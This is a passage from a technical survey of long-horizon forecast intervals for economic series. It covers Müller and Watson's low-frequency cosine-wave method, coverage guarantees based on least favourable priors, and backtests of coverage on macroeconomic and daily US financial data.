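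Most of the remaining gap between 78% and 90% comes from the σ²/T term. The repaired interval is nearly wide enough for the spread of the future average, at 91% of the correct width, but it makes no allowance for error in the sample mean. At h = T/2, that error makes the standard deviation of the forecast error 22% larger than that of the future average alone. The repaired interval should therefore cover 78% of outcomes, which matches the simulation. Widening it by a factor of √(1 + h/T) would raise coverage to about 87%. The formula that relies on normal errors leaves out the same term and had similar coverage, at 76%. Using a t distribution raised that only to 78%.

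Coverage was worse with fat tails. When shocks were so extreme that their variance was infinite, the original percentile method covered 44% of outcomes at the longest horizon with short memory, and the repaired method covered 71%. The normal-based version covered 64%, with or without a t distribution.

Long memory is a harder problem, because no reasonable adjustment for the mean explains a drop in coverage to 58%. The repaired intervals were less than half as wide as they should have been. Block resampling keeps the dependence within each block but breaks it where blocks meet, so it loses any swing longer than a block. With long memory, those swings cause most of the variation in a 130-period average. The normal-based version with a t distribution also had 58% coverage.

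Müller and Watson found that d = 0.2 is compatible with US growth in GDP per person, and their best estimate for inflation is far higher. A forecaster who applies the repaired method to growth therefore can't rule out that a 90% interval has true coverage below 60%.

For persistent series, Chudý and colleagues therefore difference the data before resampling, which makes the shocks fade quickly, and reverse the differencing before they compute the averages. This requires a value of d, which they set by judgement at 1 for interest rates and 0.5 for growth in GDP per person. A value of 0.5 implies an interval that doesn't narrow as the horizon lengthens, but Müller and Watson's estimates favour values of 0.2 or less. Müller and Watson average over many values of d instead of picking one.

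## How can an interval for the next 25 or 50 years be given reliable coverage?

The width of a long-run interval depends on persistence, and 70 years of data are too few to estimate persistence precisely. Müller and Watson therefore consider many degrees of persistence and weight each by how well it fits the slow movements in the data. They then widen the interval until it has the stated coverage even for the kind of series that is hardest to cover.

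A simpler method is to fit one I(d) model with normal shocks to the whole sample, with priors for its mean, scale and d. *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Prediction* (Mueller and Watson, 2013), an early version of the work, lists five drawbacks of this method. A single parameter has to describe both quarterly and decade-long movements, and it can't describe every form of long-run persistence. The forecaster has to defend the priors for the mean and the scale, and normal shocks are a strong assumption. The coverage is also right only on average over the prior.

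### From 270 quarters to 13 numbers

The method starts by replacing the sample with its mean and 12 coefficients. Each coefficient measures how closely the data follow one slow cosine wave. For wave j and a sample of T observations, it is

X(j) = (1/T) × the sum over t of √2·cos(jπ(t − ½)/T)·x(t)

The first wave falls from a peak at the start of the sample to a trough at the end, so X(1) is positive when early values are higher than late ones. Wave j completes j/2 cycles over the sample. With 68 years of data, the first three waves have periods of 136, 68 and 45 years, and the twelfth has a period of 11 years.

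Here is the arithmetic for a sample of only four numbers. Müller and Watson (2017), in *Long-Run Covariability*, calculated that US GDP per person grew by 2.9% a year in 1948–64, 1.4% in 1965–81, 2.1% in 1982–98 and 0.9% in 1999–2015. The first wave gives these periods weights of 1.31, 0.54, −0.54 and −1.31, so

X(1) = (1.31 × 2.9 + 0.54 × 1.4 − 0.54 × 2.1 − 1.31 × 0.9)/4 = 0.56

The value is positive because of the slowdown between the first period and the last. The second wave, with weights of 1, −1, −1 and 1, compares the ends of the sample with the middle and gives an X(2) of only about 0.08.

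Each wave's weights add up to zero, so the mean of the series has no effect on the coefficients. Müller and Watson also require the interval to scale with the data, so that it doesn't matter whether growth is measured in per cent per quarter or per year. Because of these two properties, the forecaster needs no prior for the mean or the scale.

The method discards all faster movements because a model that fits quarterly movements well can be badly wrong about decades. According to *Long Run Risk in Stationary Structural Vector Autoregressive Models* (2022), which uses US growth series that Müller and Watson also studied, correlations between quarters far apart are close to zero because short-run fluctuations swamp the slow component. A standard model estimated to predict the next quarter can therefore miss that component altogether.

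### Why the covariances are all that matters

Let Y be the future average minus the sample mean. Like the 12 coefficients, Y is a weighted average of many observations. Müller and Watson prove a central limit theorem showing that the 12 coefficients and Y are jointly normal in large samples, even if quarterly growth is not. The theorem requires that no single shock has a large effect on the averages. A rare catastrophe could break this condition, but only if it were large enough to shift the average over the whole horizon.

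A joint normal distribution with zero means depends only on its variances and covariances, which here depend on the spectrum of the series. The spectrum shows how much of the variation comes from cycles of each length. Lower frequencies correspond to longer cycles, so the part of the spectrum near frequency zero describes swings that last for decades.

For an I(0) series, the spectrum is flat near frequency zero. The 12 coefficients then have equal variances and are uncorrelated with each other and with Y, so they don't help predict whether the future average will be above or below the sample mean. For a random walk, the spectrum rises steeply as the frequency approaches zero, and the standard deviation of X(j) is proportional to 1/j, so the first coefficient is typically 12 times as large as the twelfth.

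Müller and Watson describe shapes like these, and many in between, with three parameters. At frequency ω, the spectrum is proportional to

(1/(ω² + c²))ᵈ + b²

where ω is 2π for a cycle as long as the sample.

- d sets how steeply the spectrum rises towards frequency zero. With b = c = 0, the series is I(d).
- c stops the rise at very low frequencies, so the series eventually returns to its mean. With d = 1 and b = 0, this is an AR(1) with φ = 1 − c/T.
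- b adds the same amount at every frequency, which amounts to I(0) noise on top of the slow component. With d = 1 and c = 0, the series fluctuates around a mean that itself follows a random walk. Econometricians call this the local-level model.

A wandering mean is hard to detect in the local-level model. With b = 0.1, for example, it contributes more variation than the noise only in cycles longer than about 63% of the sample, or 43 years in a 68-year sample. Only the first three of the 12 waves are that long.

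### The interval when persistence is known

If the forecaster knew b, c and d, the rest would be a standard regression of Y on the 12 coefficients:

future average = sample mean + predicted part of Y ± t·s·v

Here v is the standard deviation of the part of Y that the coefficients can't predict, and s is a scale factor estimated from the 12 coefficients. Because s is estimated from 12 numbers, t comes from a Student-t distribution with 12 degrees of freedom. At the 90% level, t is 1.78, compared with 1.645 for a normal distribution.

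For an I(0) series, the predicted part is zero and the formula becomes the one for the 1946 growth forecast. For a random walk, the predicted part moves the centre of the interval to the end point of the smooth curve that the 12 waves trace through the data, which is roughly the latest level without the short-run noise. If the horizon is half the sample length, using 12 coefficients instead of the exact last value makes v about 5% larger.

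### Averaging over persistence

The values of b, c and d are unknown, so Müller and Watson first build a Bayesian interval. Its prior sets b and c to zero and treats every value of d from −0.4 to 1 as equally likely. The predictive density is a weighted average of the Student-t densities for each d, with more weight on the values of d that fit the 12 coefficients better. Lunsford and West approximate this average with eight values of d, from −0.4 to 1 in steps of 0.2.

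The evidence about d comes from the relative sizes of the coefficients. If all 12 were the same size, the data would be about 50 times as likely under d = 0 as under d = 1. If they shrank in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the data would be about 2,400 times as likely under d = 1 as under d = 0. Real coefficients are much less regular, so the evidence is usually weaker. For US inflation, the ratio is only about ten.

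The densities for different values of d also have different centres, so their average can be lopsided. For US growth, a larger d widens the density and lowers its centre, so the Bayesian density has a longer lower tail.

Averaging over persistence affects long forecasts more than short ones. Suppose an AR(1) has φ = 0.9 or φ = 0.98 with equal probability. The forecaster expects 94% of today's deviation from the mean to remain after one quarter and 6.6% after 100 quarters, while an AR(1) with φ = 0.94 would retain only 0.2% after 100 quarters. The φ = 0.9 model contributes almost nothing at that horizon, so the forecast matches that of an AR(1) with φ = 0.973. *Forecasting with Uncertain Persistence*, by Flynn, Meinert and Sastry, shows that uncertainty about persistence always makes forecasts more persistent in this way. Even a correct Bayesian forecast can react too little to news at short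 horizons and too much at long ones when persistence is uncertain.

### Guaranteeing coverage in the worst case

The Bayesian interval has the right coverage on average over its prior, but not for every value of d. Müller and Watson computed the coverage of this interval and two enlarged intervals for a horizon half the sample length. The table shows the percentage of outcomes each interval covers.

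| Nominal coverage and type of series | Bayesian | Enlarged to hold for every d | Enlarged to hold for every b, c and d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, average over the prior | 90 | 93 | 94 |
| 90%, worst d with b = c = 0 | 81 | 90 | 90 |
| 90%, worst b, c and d | 81 | 84 | 90 |
| 67%, average over the prior | 67 | 71 | 73 |
| 67%, worst d with b = c = 0 | 55 | 67 | 68 |
| 67%, worst b, c and d | 54 | 57 | 67 |

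The Bayesian interval's coverage is close to its lowest when the series is a random walk, because the interval still gives some weight to less persistent series. The interval that protects against every d still covers only 57% at the 67% level for some combinations of b, c and d, so Müller and Watson recommend the version in the last column.

To see how the enlargement works, suppose the forecast error is normal with a standard deviation of either 1 or 3, and the data give no information about which. With equal prior weights, the Bayesian 90% interval is ±3.85. It covers almost every outcome if the standard deviation is 1 but only 80% if it is 3. To cover at least 90% in both cases, the forecaster needs ±4.93, which is the Bayesian interval for a prior that puts all its weight on a standard deviation of 3. Statisticians call such a prior the least favourable distribution, because it makes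 the required coverage hardest to reach with a short interval.

With three unknown parameters and some evidence about them in the data, finding these weights takes a numerical search:

1. Choose trial weights for the possible values of b, c and d.
2. Find the shortest interval that has 90% coverage on average over those weights. "Shortest" refers to length relative to the interval for known parameters, averaged over d. Otherwise the very wide intervals for near-random walks would dominate the comparison.
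3. Compute the coverage for each combination of b, c and d.
4. If coverage is below 90% anywhere, move weight towards those combinations and return to step 2.

Once the interval has at least 90% coverage for every combination, no shorter interval can do the same. Any interval that did would also have at least 90% coverage on average over the final weights, and step 2 has already found the shortest interval with that average coverage. In practice, the search stops at approximately least favourable weights, and the interval is within a small tolerance of the shortest.

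In the small example, the least favourable case was the one with the largest errors. In the real problem, most of the weight falls on series whose spectrum is nearly flat but rises steeply at frequencies very close to zero, as in a local-level model with a moderate b. The noise makes the series look I(0) while its mean wanders, so a forecaster is likely to choose an interval that is too narrow. The random walk is a less difficult case because its large, slow waves give a strong hint of its persistence.

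Müller and Watson also require the enlarged interval to contain the Bayesian one. Without this requirement, an interval could have 90% coverage over many samples but be far too short, or even empty, in some of them. Bob's [0, 0] forecasts for a quarter of his patients have the same fault.

### Breaks in level and volatility

The guarantee holds in large samples for series that the three parameters can describe. Real economies also have sudden breaks, so Müller and Watson simulated series with breaks modelled on post-war US data. Each simulation had 65 years of data and a forecast horizon half as long. In the first four set-ups below, breaks were either small or large and came on average every 10 or 65 years. The table shows coverage of nominal 90% intervals without breaks and in the worst break case.

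| Simulated series, with the US data it imitates | Bayesian, no breaks | Bayesian, worst case | Enlarged, no breaks | Enlarged, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I(0) with breaks in its mean (productivity growth) | 94 | 85 | 95 | 90 |
| AR(1) with φ = 0.98 and breaks in its mean (bond yields) | 89 | 88 | 94 | 93 |
| I(0) with breaks in volatility (Great Moderation) | 94 | 92 | 95 | 94 |
| Wandering mean with breaks in the volatility of its shocks (inflation) | 81 | 73 | 90 | 79 |
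| AR(1) whose coefficients and volatility all change (Treasury bill rates) | 88 | 80 | 93 | 85 |

Breaks in the mean reduce the enlarged interval's coverage only a little, since many small shifts in the mean look like a random walk, which the method allows for. Coverage falls to 79% in a simulation where the mean wanders and the volatility of its shocks changes often and by a lot. The central limit theorem allows only temporary shifts in volatility, but volatility in this simulation follows its own random walk. At the 67% level, the enlarged interval never covered less than 65%, so the loss of coverage is mostly in the tails.

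Müller and Watson judge their safeguards mostly adequate for series like those of the post-war United States. This is fair for growth, but the set-up with 79% coverage imitates inflation, so a nominal 90% interval for inflation may have coverage closer to 80%. Intervals for inflation are much wider than those for growth. The simulated volatility shifts were also smaller than the fall in US growth volatility after 1946, and volatility rose as often as it fell in the simulations. Müller and Watson suggest modelling volatility explicitly when a shift of that size is likely.

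### Twenty-five years of US growth and inflation

Müller and Watson applied the method to US data from 1947 to 2014. The table shows their intervals for average annual growth in GDP per person and average consumer price inflation from 2014 to 2039, in per cent.

| | Growth, 67% | Growth, 90% | Inflation, 67% | Inflation, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I(0) formula | 1.4 to 2.5 | 0.9 to 3.0 | 2.3 to 4.8 | 1.4 to 5.7 |
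| Bayesian | 1.3 to 2.6 | 0.7 to 3.0 | 0.3 to 4.8 | −1.8 to 6.5 |
| Enlarged | 1.2 to 2.6 | −0.3 to 3.0 | 0.3 to 4.8 | −2.6 to 6.8 |

For growth, the I(0) and Bayesian intervals are similar because the data are more consistent with low persistence. For inflation, the Bayesian 90% interval is 8.3 points wide, compared with 2.3 for growth. Part of the difference comes from inflation's larger slow waves, including the long rise to 1980 and the long fall after it, which make even the I(0) interval twice as wide for inflation as for growth. The rest comes from persistence. If inflation doesn't reliably return to a fixed mean, a rise like that of the 1970s could raise the average for the whole forecast period.

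Persistence also changes where the interval is centred. The I(0) interval for inflation is centred on the post-war average of about 3.6%, while the Bayesian 67% interval is centred on about 2.6% because inflation was low at the end of the sample.

Under the inflation interval, the price level in 2039 could be anywhere from about a third lower than in 2014 to five times as high. Müller and Watson defend this width with the example of Japan, where average inflation over ten years was below zero in every year from 2003 to 2013. They also compare their results with the prices of derivatives that pay out according to average inflation over ten years. In 2011 these prices implied a probability of about 15% for deflation and 30% for inflation above 4%, compared with 11% and 28% from the Bayesian density. The agreement is reassuring, although market prices include a risk premium and so aren't pure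 forecasts.

### What the forecaster still has to choose

The uncertainty about Y depends almost entirely on cycles longer than a sixth of the sample, and setting the number of waves, q, to 12 covers exactly those. More waves give more information about scale and persistence, and raising q from 12 to 24 would shorten the interval by about 8% on average. But with 68 years of data, the 24th wave has a period of less than six years, the length of a business cycle, so the three parameters would have to describe recessions as well as long swings.

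The choice of q matters more for some intervals than this average suggests. The lower end of the Bayesian 67% interval for US growth over 25 years is 0.6% with 6 waves, 1.3% with 12 and 1.5% with 24. Recent slow growth has more influence with 6 waves, probably because six coefficients contain little information about persistence. The lower end of the enlarged 90% interval for growth is −0.8%, −0.3% and 0.0% with the same three values of q.

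The Bayesian interval also depends on the prior for d. With d uniform between −0.4 and 1, more than a third of the prior weight is on values above 0.5, for which intervals widen as the horizon grows. A forecaster who finds such values implausible for growth and gives them less weight would get a narrower Bayesian interval. The range of d also affects the enlarged interval, because the guarantee applies only to series whose d falls within that range. Mueller and Watson let d go up to 1.5 in the 2013 version of their paper but only up to 1 in the published version, on the grounds that growth rates, inflation and asset returns don't need higher values.

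### Is the guarantee worth the width?

Guaranteeing coverage widens the interval even when the series is far from the worst case. If growth is I(0), the enlarged 90% interval covers about 95% of outcomes. For US growth, the 90% interval widens from 2.3 to 3.3 percentage points, all of it at the lower end. At the Bayesian lower limit of 0.7% a year, GDP per person would rise by 19% in 25 years, while at the enlarged interval's limit of −0.3% it would fall by about 7%. A Bayesian can reasonably object that the forecaster has widened the interval to cover a case that may never occur. The amount of widening depends on the series and the coverage level, since the 90% interval for inflation widens by only 13% and the 67% intervals hardly change.

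The objection is strongest when the data make the worst case very unlikely, but they don't make a slowly wandering growth rate very unlikely. If growth were I(0) with its post-war long-run standard deviation of 2.6, averages over 17 years would have a standard deviation of 0.63 points. The four 17-year averages since 1948 have a standard deviation of 0.87 points, and I(0) growth would produce a spread at least that large about one time in eight. That isn't enough to reject I(0), but it doesn't rule out a wandering mean either.

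More data hardly help. *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019) used up to 118 years of data on 113 countries to estimate how much the trend growth rate varies, and the posterior was almost the same as the prior. A Bayesian interval for growth therefore depends on an assumption about trend growth that can't be checked against the data. The enlarged interval reduces that dependence.

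Which interval is better depends on who will use it. Someone with a defensible prior and a single decision to make can use the Bayesian interval. An institution that publishes one interval for readers with different priors has more reason to use the enlarged one, as does a pension fund that would be ruined by 25 years of stagnation. At the 67% level, the two intervals differ little for growth and inflation.

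### Many countries and newer methods

Müller and Watson's method handles one series at a time. They expected extending it to two or more series to be difficult, because it would require a flexible but manageable description of the joint spectrum and least favourable distributions for many parameters. *Long-Run Covariability* solves a version of the problem for pairs of series, but it uses least favourable distributions to build confidence intervals for long-run correlations, not for forecasts.

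The 113-country model forecasts each country's log GDP per person as the sum of a global factor and a country-specific deviation. The global growth rate drifts slowly around a long-run mean, and each deviation fades at its own rate, sometimes over centuries. This model fits the slow waves, along with a linear trend, to the level of GDP. For countries with all 118 years of data, it keeps only movements lasting longer than about 15 years.

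Modeling countries jointly usually narrows the intervals and prevents some implausible forecasts. When Müller and colleagues modeled each country separately, the median forecast for South Korea's GDP per person in 100 years was more than six times that of the United States. Their joint model rules this out by assuming that all countries eventually converge on the same growth path.

The joint model's drawbacks are that it has more than 800 parameters and that its intervals are purely Bayesian and are not widened to guarantee coverage. The intervals are also sensitive to the prior for the variability of trend growth. A prior that favours more variability widens them and lowers the median forecast, because the slow growth of recent decades is then more likely to last under the model.

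*Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series* (2026) also extends conformal prediction to series with long memory. It derives a bound on how far coverage can be from the stated level when shocks are normally distributed. If the forecast is the sample mean, part of this bound shrinks in proportion to n^(2d−1), where n is the number of observations averaged and d is higher for more persistent series. Doubling n cuts that part by 34% when d = 0.2 but by only 13% when d = 0.4, so the guarantee improves slowly with more data when a series is persistent.

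*Conformal Coverage of Time Series* (2026) provides a test of coverage for cases where misses are correlated over long periods. The test estimates from the forecast errors how persistent this correlation is and adjusts the standard error of the coverage rate to match, which could make backtests of persistent series more reliable. But the paper's conformal intervals are for single future values, and the method needs many past errors at the horizon of interest, more than any country has for a 25-year average.

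## How have long-horizon intervals done in backtests?

Lunsford and West ran the broadest backtest of long-run intervals on macroeconomic data. They tested 68% intervals for averages over the next 10, 25 and 50 years on 136 series, covering ten variables in 7 to 18 countries each.

Lunsford and West compared six models. Three are simple: an AR(1), a random walk, and a model that treats years as independent draws around a constant mean. The other three use Müller and Watson's slow cosine waves. One of these assumes an I(0) series, one assumes an I(1) series, and one gives the Bayesian interval that averages over values of d. Lunsford and West did not test the enlarged intervals, so their results apply only to the versions without a coverage guarantee.

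The AR(1) intervals allow for error in the estimated mean but treat the estimate of φ as exact. Lunsford and West first correct that estimate for its downward bias, and the correction is large with 48 years of data. An estimate of 0.85 becomes 0.93, and any estimate of 0.92 or more becomes at least 1, in which case they use the random walk instead. This simple method therefore handles a wide range of persistence.

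### Coverage at 10, 25 and 50 years

Lunsford and West divide the variables into two groups. Six are plausibly stationary, meaning they seem to return to a stable mean: growth in GDP per person, productivity, money and population, plus inflation and equity returns. The other four are more persistent: short-term and long-term interest rates, real exchange rates, and the ratio of investment to GDP. The table shows the median coverage, in per cent, of the nominal 68% intervals.

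| Model | Stationary, 10 years | Stationary, 25 years | Stationary, 50 years | Persistent, 10 years | Persistent, 25 years | Persistent, 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent years | 50 | 42 | 27 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| AR(1) | 70 | 66 | 54 | 55 | 40 | 31 |
| Bayesian, d unknown | 73 | 67 | 58 | 56 | 39 | 33 |
| Random walk | 95 | 98 | 100 | 70 | 72 | 78 |

For the stationary variables, the AR(1) and Bayesian intervals were close to nominal coverage at 10 and 25 years. For the persistent variables, only the random walk and the I(1) version of Müller and Watson's method came close. Lunsford and West conclude that reasonably calibrated models exist for horizons up to 25 years but not for 50. In the 2026 version, published in the *Journal of Econometrics*, they reach the same conclusions for 10 and 25 years.

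Individual series varied a lot around these medians. For the stationary variables, the middle half of the AR(1) coverage rates ran from 61% to 80% at 10 years and from 53% to 78% at 25 years. Chance alone could produce that much variation, so it is no evidence against the AR(1). If every interval truly had 68% coverage and each series had ten separate 10-year windows or four separate 25-year windows, the middle half would run from about 58% to 78% at 10 years and from 52% to 84% at 25. However, a test this noisy would also miss a moderate fault in the model.

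At 50 years, the middle half ran from 28% to 80%. The PITs show that the forecasts were too low. Lunsford and West found that 43% of outcomes for the stationary variables fell in the top fifth of the AR(1) distribution and only 10% in the bottom fifth, and the Bayesian distribution had almost the same imbalance. Intervals that were correctly centred but too narrow would have left too many outcomes at both ends. The forecasts were probably too low because growth and inflation after 1945 were much higher than the earlier data suggested.

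Those decades dominate the 50-year test. Of its 53 overlapping windows for GDP growth, 42 contain the year 1960 and 46 contain 1975. The data have room for only two 50-year windows that don't overlap, and a correct 68% interval would miss both about 10% of the time.

Averaging over 17 countries reduces the uncertainty about coverage only a little. If hits (outcomes that fall inside the interval) had a correlation of 0.3 between countries, average coverage at 50 years would still have a standard error of about 19 percentage points. The AR(1)'s 54% coverage is within one standard error of the nominal 68%. The 50-year results therefore show that all six models did badly in the twentieth century, but they can't show that the models would do as badly over the next 50 years.

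### Why the best model depends on the variable

Variables differ widely within the two groups. The table shows each variable's median estimate of φ and the median coverage, in per cent, of three models at 25 years.

| Variable | Countries | φ | AR(1) | Bayesian, d unknown | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | 18 | 0.10 | 59 | 65 | 99 |
| Equity returns | 11 | 0.18 | 63 | 55 | 96 |
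| GDP growth per person | 17 | 0.24 | 72 | 65 | 99 |
| Inflation | 17 | 0.62 | 67 | 71 | 97 |
| Money growth | 12 | 0.64 | 65 | 66 | 99 |
| Population growth | 17 | 0.81 | 67 | 69 | 94 |
| Real exchange rate | 16 | 0.88 | 56 | 54 | 82 |
| Short-term interest rate | 9 | 0.90 | 30 | 25 | 48 |
| Investment ratio | 7 | 0.96 | 59 | 54 | 83 |
| Long-term interest rate | 12 | 1.00 | 25 | 27 | 24 |

Random-walk intervals for growth are too wide because the model treats every good or bad year as permanent. Suppose annual growth varies independently with a standard deviation of 4 points. With 48 years of data, the correct 68% interval for average growth over the next 25 years is about ±1 point. Assuming a random walk gives about ±17 points, which covers every plausible outcome. The opposite mistake, treating a persistent variable as independent from year to year, gives intervals that cover only 4%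 to 10% of outcomes at 25 years.

For growth in GDP per person, even the model that treats years as independent did well. Its median coverage was 65% at 10 years and 70% at 25 years, close to the AR(1)'s 70% and 72%. For population growth, which is much more persistent, the same model covered only 28% and 24%.

The random walk's coverage at 25 years varied widely among the persistent variables. It was 82% or 83% for exchange rates and investment ratios, 48% for short-term interest rates and 24% for long-term rates, so the median of 72% looks good but isn't representative of any of them. Lunsford and West judge the random walk tolerably calibrated at this horizon because its PITs are spread fairly evenly. But they pooled the PITs of all four variables, so intervals too wide for some variables can offset intervals too narrow for others.

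No model worked for long-term interest rates. The Bayesian and I(1) versions of Müller and Watson's method did best, but the median coverage of both at 25 years was only 27%. The I(1) version assumes that rates are persistent, so failing to recognise persistence can't be the whole explanation. A likelier cause is that rates moved much less in the early data than later. If a rate typically changes by 0.2 points a year, the random-walk interval for its 25-year average is only about ±0.6 points, while long-term rates in many countries rose by several points between the 1950s and the early 1980s. The changes also tended to go in the same direction for decades, which a random walk with independent changes doesn't allow for.

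A model with changing regimes may do better than the six in the long backtest, which all have constant parameters. Lunsford and West cite work by Hashem Pesaran, Davide Pettenuzzo and Allan Timmermann, who found that Bayesian methods with regime changes forecast interest rates well, although only five years ahead. Lunsford and West leave structural change to future research.

The sample can affect even the choice of group. The median estimate of d for inflation was 0.2 in Lunsford and West's samples, which start in the 1870s, while Müller and Watson's best estimate from post-war US data was 0.65. An economist with only the post-war data might have chosen a much wider interval than an economist with the full record.

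The random walk's results also benefit from hindsight. We can recommend it for persistent variables after seeing 150 years of data, but a forecaster in 1918 had only 48 years from which to judge persistence. The AR(1) and Bayesian methods estimated persistence from the data available at each date, and their 25-year intervals covered only 54% to 59% of outcomes for exchange rates and investment ratios. As a check, Lunsford and West regrouped the series by each one's estimated d, and the results barely changed. But they estimated d on samples running to about 2010, so the regrouping uses hindsight too.

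### Widths and Winkler scores

Better coverage mostly came from wider intervals. For the stationary variables at 25 years, the AR(1) intervals were typically 1.5 times as wide as those that assume independent years, and the Bayesian intervals 1.7 times as wide. The random-walk intervals were 14 times as wide. For the persistent variables, the AR(1) intervals were 3.7 times as wide and the random-walk intervals 6.5 times as wide.

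The Winkler score penalizes both width and misses, so it shows whether the extra width prevented enough misses to justify it. The table gives median scores at 25 years relative to the model with independent years, so a value below 1 is better than that model.

| Model | Stationary | Persistent |
|---|---|---|
| I(0), cosine waves | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| AR(1) | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Bayesian, d unknown | 1.02 | 0.75 |
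| Random walk | 4.99 | 0.83 |
| I(1), cosine waves | 2.26 | 0.85 |

For the stationary variables, the AR(1) and the model with independent years had almost the same score, although one covered 66% of outcomes and the other 42%. Lunsford and West see this as good news because the forecaster gets better calibration without a worse score. It also shows that the score changes little when 68% intervals are too narrow. With normal errors and the correct centre, an interval that is 44% too narrow covers 42% of outcomes, but its expected score is only 11% worse than the correct interval's. Someone who needs the stated probability to be right should therefore also check coverage.

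No model was clearly best. For the persistent variables, the Bayesian and AR(1) intervals had better scores at 25 years, while the random walk intervals had better coverage. The random walk still had the lowest (best) score of the six models in 27% of cases, more than any other model.

When the latest value of a persistent variable was used to forecast its future average, the typical error at 10 years was 31% smaller than when the historical mean was used. At 25 years it was 11% larger, and at 50 years 24% larger. Random-walk intervals, which are centred on the latest value, still covered more outcomes at both of these longer horizons because they were so wide.

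### A year of daily data in place of 65 years

Two or four separate windows per country are too few to show whether a method works, so Müller and Watson looked for data with many more. Their method depends on the ratio of the horizon to the sample length, not on whether an observation is a day or a quarter. They therefore used 260 trading days, about a year, to forecast the average over the next 130. These are the same numbers of observations as in a forecast of the next 32 years or so from 65 years of quarterly data.

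They applied the method to three US series:

- daily stock returns from 1926 to 2014, which are close to I(0);
- the squares of those returns, which measure volatility and have long memory;
- the daily interest rate on three-month Treasury bills from 1954, which is highly persistent.

Müller and Watson moved the window forward one day at a time. This gave 23,145 forecasts for each of the stock series, equivalent to 178 non-overlapping ones, and 15,007 for Treasury bills, equivalent to 115. With 115 independent forecasts, the standard error of a 90% interval's measured coverage is 2.8 percentage points, so the test can detect coverage errors that would go undetected in macroeconomic data.

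Chudý and colleagues repeated the exercise with the same sample length and horizon but compared more methods. These included their own repaired interval, which resamples blocks of data, and a formula that assumes normal errors and uses a t distribution. They also tested bootstrap intervals in the style of Pascual and colleagues. They built one version from a model of the daily series, averaging its simulated values, and another from a model fitted directly to past 130-day averages. The table shows the coverage of nominal 90% intervals in both papers, in per cent.

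| Test and method | Stock returns | Squared returns | Treasury bill rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Watson: I(0) formula | 88 | 69 | 24 |
| Müller and Watson: Bayesian | 92 | 84 | 73 |
| Müller and Watson: enlarged | 93 | 88 | 85 |
| Chudý and colleagues: I(0) formula | 85 | 68 | 25 |
| Chudý and colleagues: Bayesian | 93 | 83 | 72 |
| Chudý and colleagues: enlarged | 96 | 86 | 72 |
| Chudý and colleagues: block resampling | 82 | 87 | 76 |
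| Chudý and colleagues: normal formula with t | 78 | 89 | 82 |
| Chudý and colleagues: bootstrap, daily model | 63 | 52 | 46 |
| Chudý and colleagues: bootstrap, model of averages | 74 | 52 | 47 |

The enlarged interval worked as intended in Müller and Watson's own test. For Treasury bill rates, the Bayesian interval's coverage was six standard errors below nominal, while the enlarged interval's was less than two below. Their earlier simulation of these rates with changing volatility gave a similar result.

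The bootstrap intervals did worst, even though Chudý and colleagues favoured them by fitting each bootstrap with constant volatility and with GARCH and reporting only the better coverage. But they did not re-estimate the coefficients in each simulated history, and they capped d at 0.5, which is too low for an interest rate that behaves like a random walk. With coverage of 68%, the simple analytic formula even beat the bootstrap for Treasury bills when they modelled the averages directly.

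Block resampling and the formula with a t distribution both need a value of d, which Chudý and colleagues chose for each series. They used 0 for stock returns, 0.5 for squared returns and 1 for Treasury bills, in line with what economists already knew about these series. Müller and Watson's method had to infer d from 260 observations. The comparison therefore favours the resampling method, because someone forecasting growth over the next 30 years has no such knowledge.

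Width explains some of the other differences. For stock returns, the enlarged interval was 43% wider than the actual spread of the 130-day averages, so it covered too many outcomes. The block-resampling interval was 23% narrower than that spread, so it covered too few.

Chudý and colleagues also tested shorter horizons. For Treasury bills, every method covered a smaller share of outcomes at 130 days than at 20, except the bootstrap from the daily model, which covered less than half at both. Block resampling covered 89% of outcomes at 20 days and 76% at 130, the Bayesian interval 90% and 72%, and the I(0) formula 64% and 25%. A horizon of 20 days is less than a tenth of the sample, roughly the same proportion as a five-year forecast made from 65 years of data.

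### Why do the two papers disagree about Treasury bills?

The enlarged 90% interval for Treasury bill rates covered 85% of outcomes in Müller and Watson's backtest and 72% in Chudý and colleagues'. Müller and Watson used every possible starting day, while Chudý and colleagues moved forward 130 days at a time, which left them with 116 forecasts. With a sample of that size, 72% is almost four standard errors below 85%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

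Bad luck is also unlikely because unlucky windows would have lowered the rates in the table's other rows too, and those are nearly the same in both papers. The I(0) formula covered 24% in one paper and 25% in the other, and the Bayesian interval covered 73% and 72%. The two papers also seem to use the same data. Müller and Watson's 15,007 forecasts imply 15,396 daily rates, exactly the number Chudý and colleagues report, although the papers give different end dates.

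The difference must therefore come from the enlargement. The enlarged interval always contains the Bayesian one, so it must contain the outcome at least as often. In 12% of the windows in Müller and Watson's test, only the enlarged interval contained the outcome, which would be about 14 windows out of 116. In the test by Chudý and colleagues, both intervals contained the outcome in 84 of the 116 windows, and their median widths were the same to two decimal places.

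At the 67% level, the enlargement also left coverage for Treasury bills unchanged at 56% in the later paper, but raised it from 53% to 65% in Müller and Watson's test. Stock returns should need little enlargement, yet their coverage rose from 73% to 82% in the later paper, compared with 71% to 73% in Müller and Watson's test. The later implementation apparently widened the intervals in the wrong cases.

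Two steps in that implementation could be responsible. The first is the prior. Chudý and colleagues describe one that gives equal weight to all combinations of b, c and d, while Müller and Watson's sets b and c to zero. This could have changed the enlargement, but the Bayesian intervals would probably have differed too, and they hardly differed. The second is the numerical search for the least favourable weights and the optimisation that follows it, which are the hardest parts of the method to reproduce. An error there would affect only the enlarged interval.

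The 85% is the more credible figure. Müller and Watson's calculations show that the Bayesian interval covers too little when a series is close to a random walk, so an enlargement that leaves the Treasury bill results unchanged isn't correcting the problem. This weakens the later paper's finding that resampling beats Müller and Watson's method for interest rates. The best of that paper's resampling intervals covered 82%, against 85% for the correctly enlarged interval, and the 3-point difference is within the margin of error.

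### Can days stand in for decades?

Daily data can show whether a method works at a given degree of persistence when the horizon is half the sample, but not which financial series, if any, behaves like growth or inflation. If growth resembles stock returns, a nominal 90% interval should cover about 90% of outcomes, but if inflation resembles Treasury bill rates, the Bayesian interval would cover less than three-quarters. All three daily series also come from US financial markets, and a year of trading days rarely contains anything comparable to a world war, a change of monetary system or a fall in birth rates.

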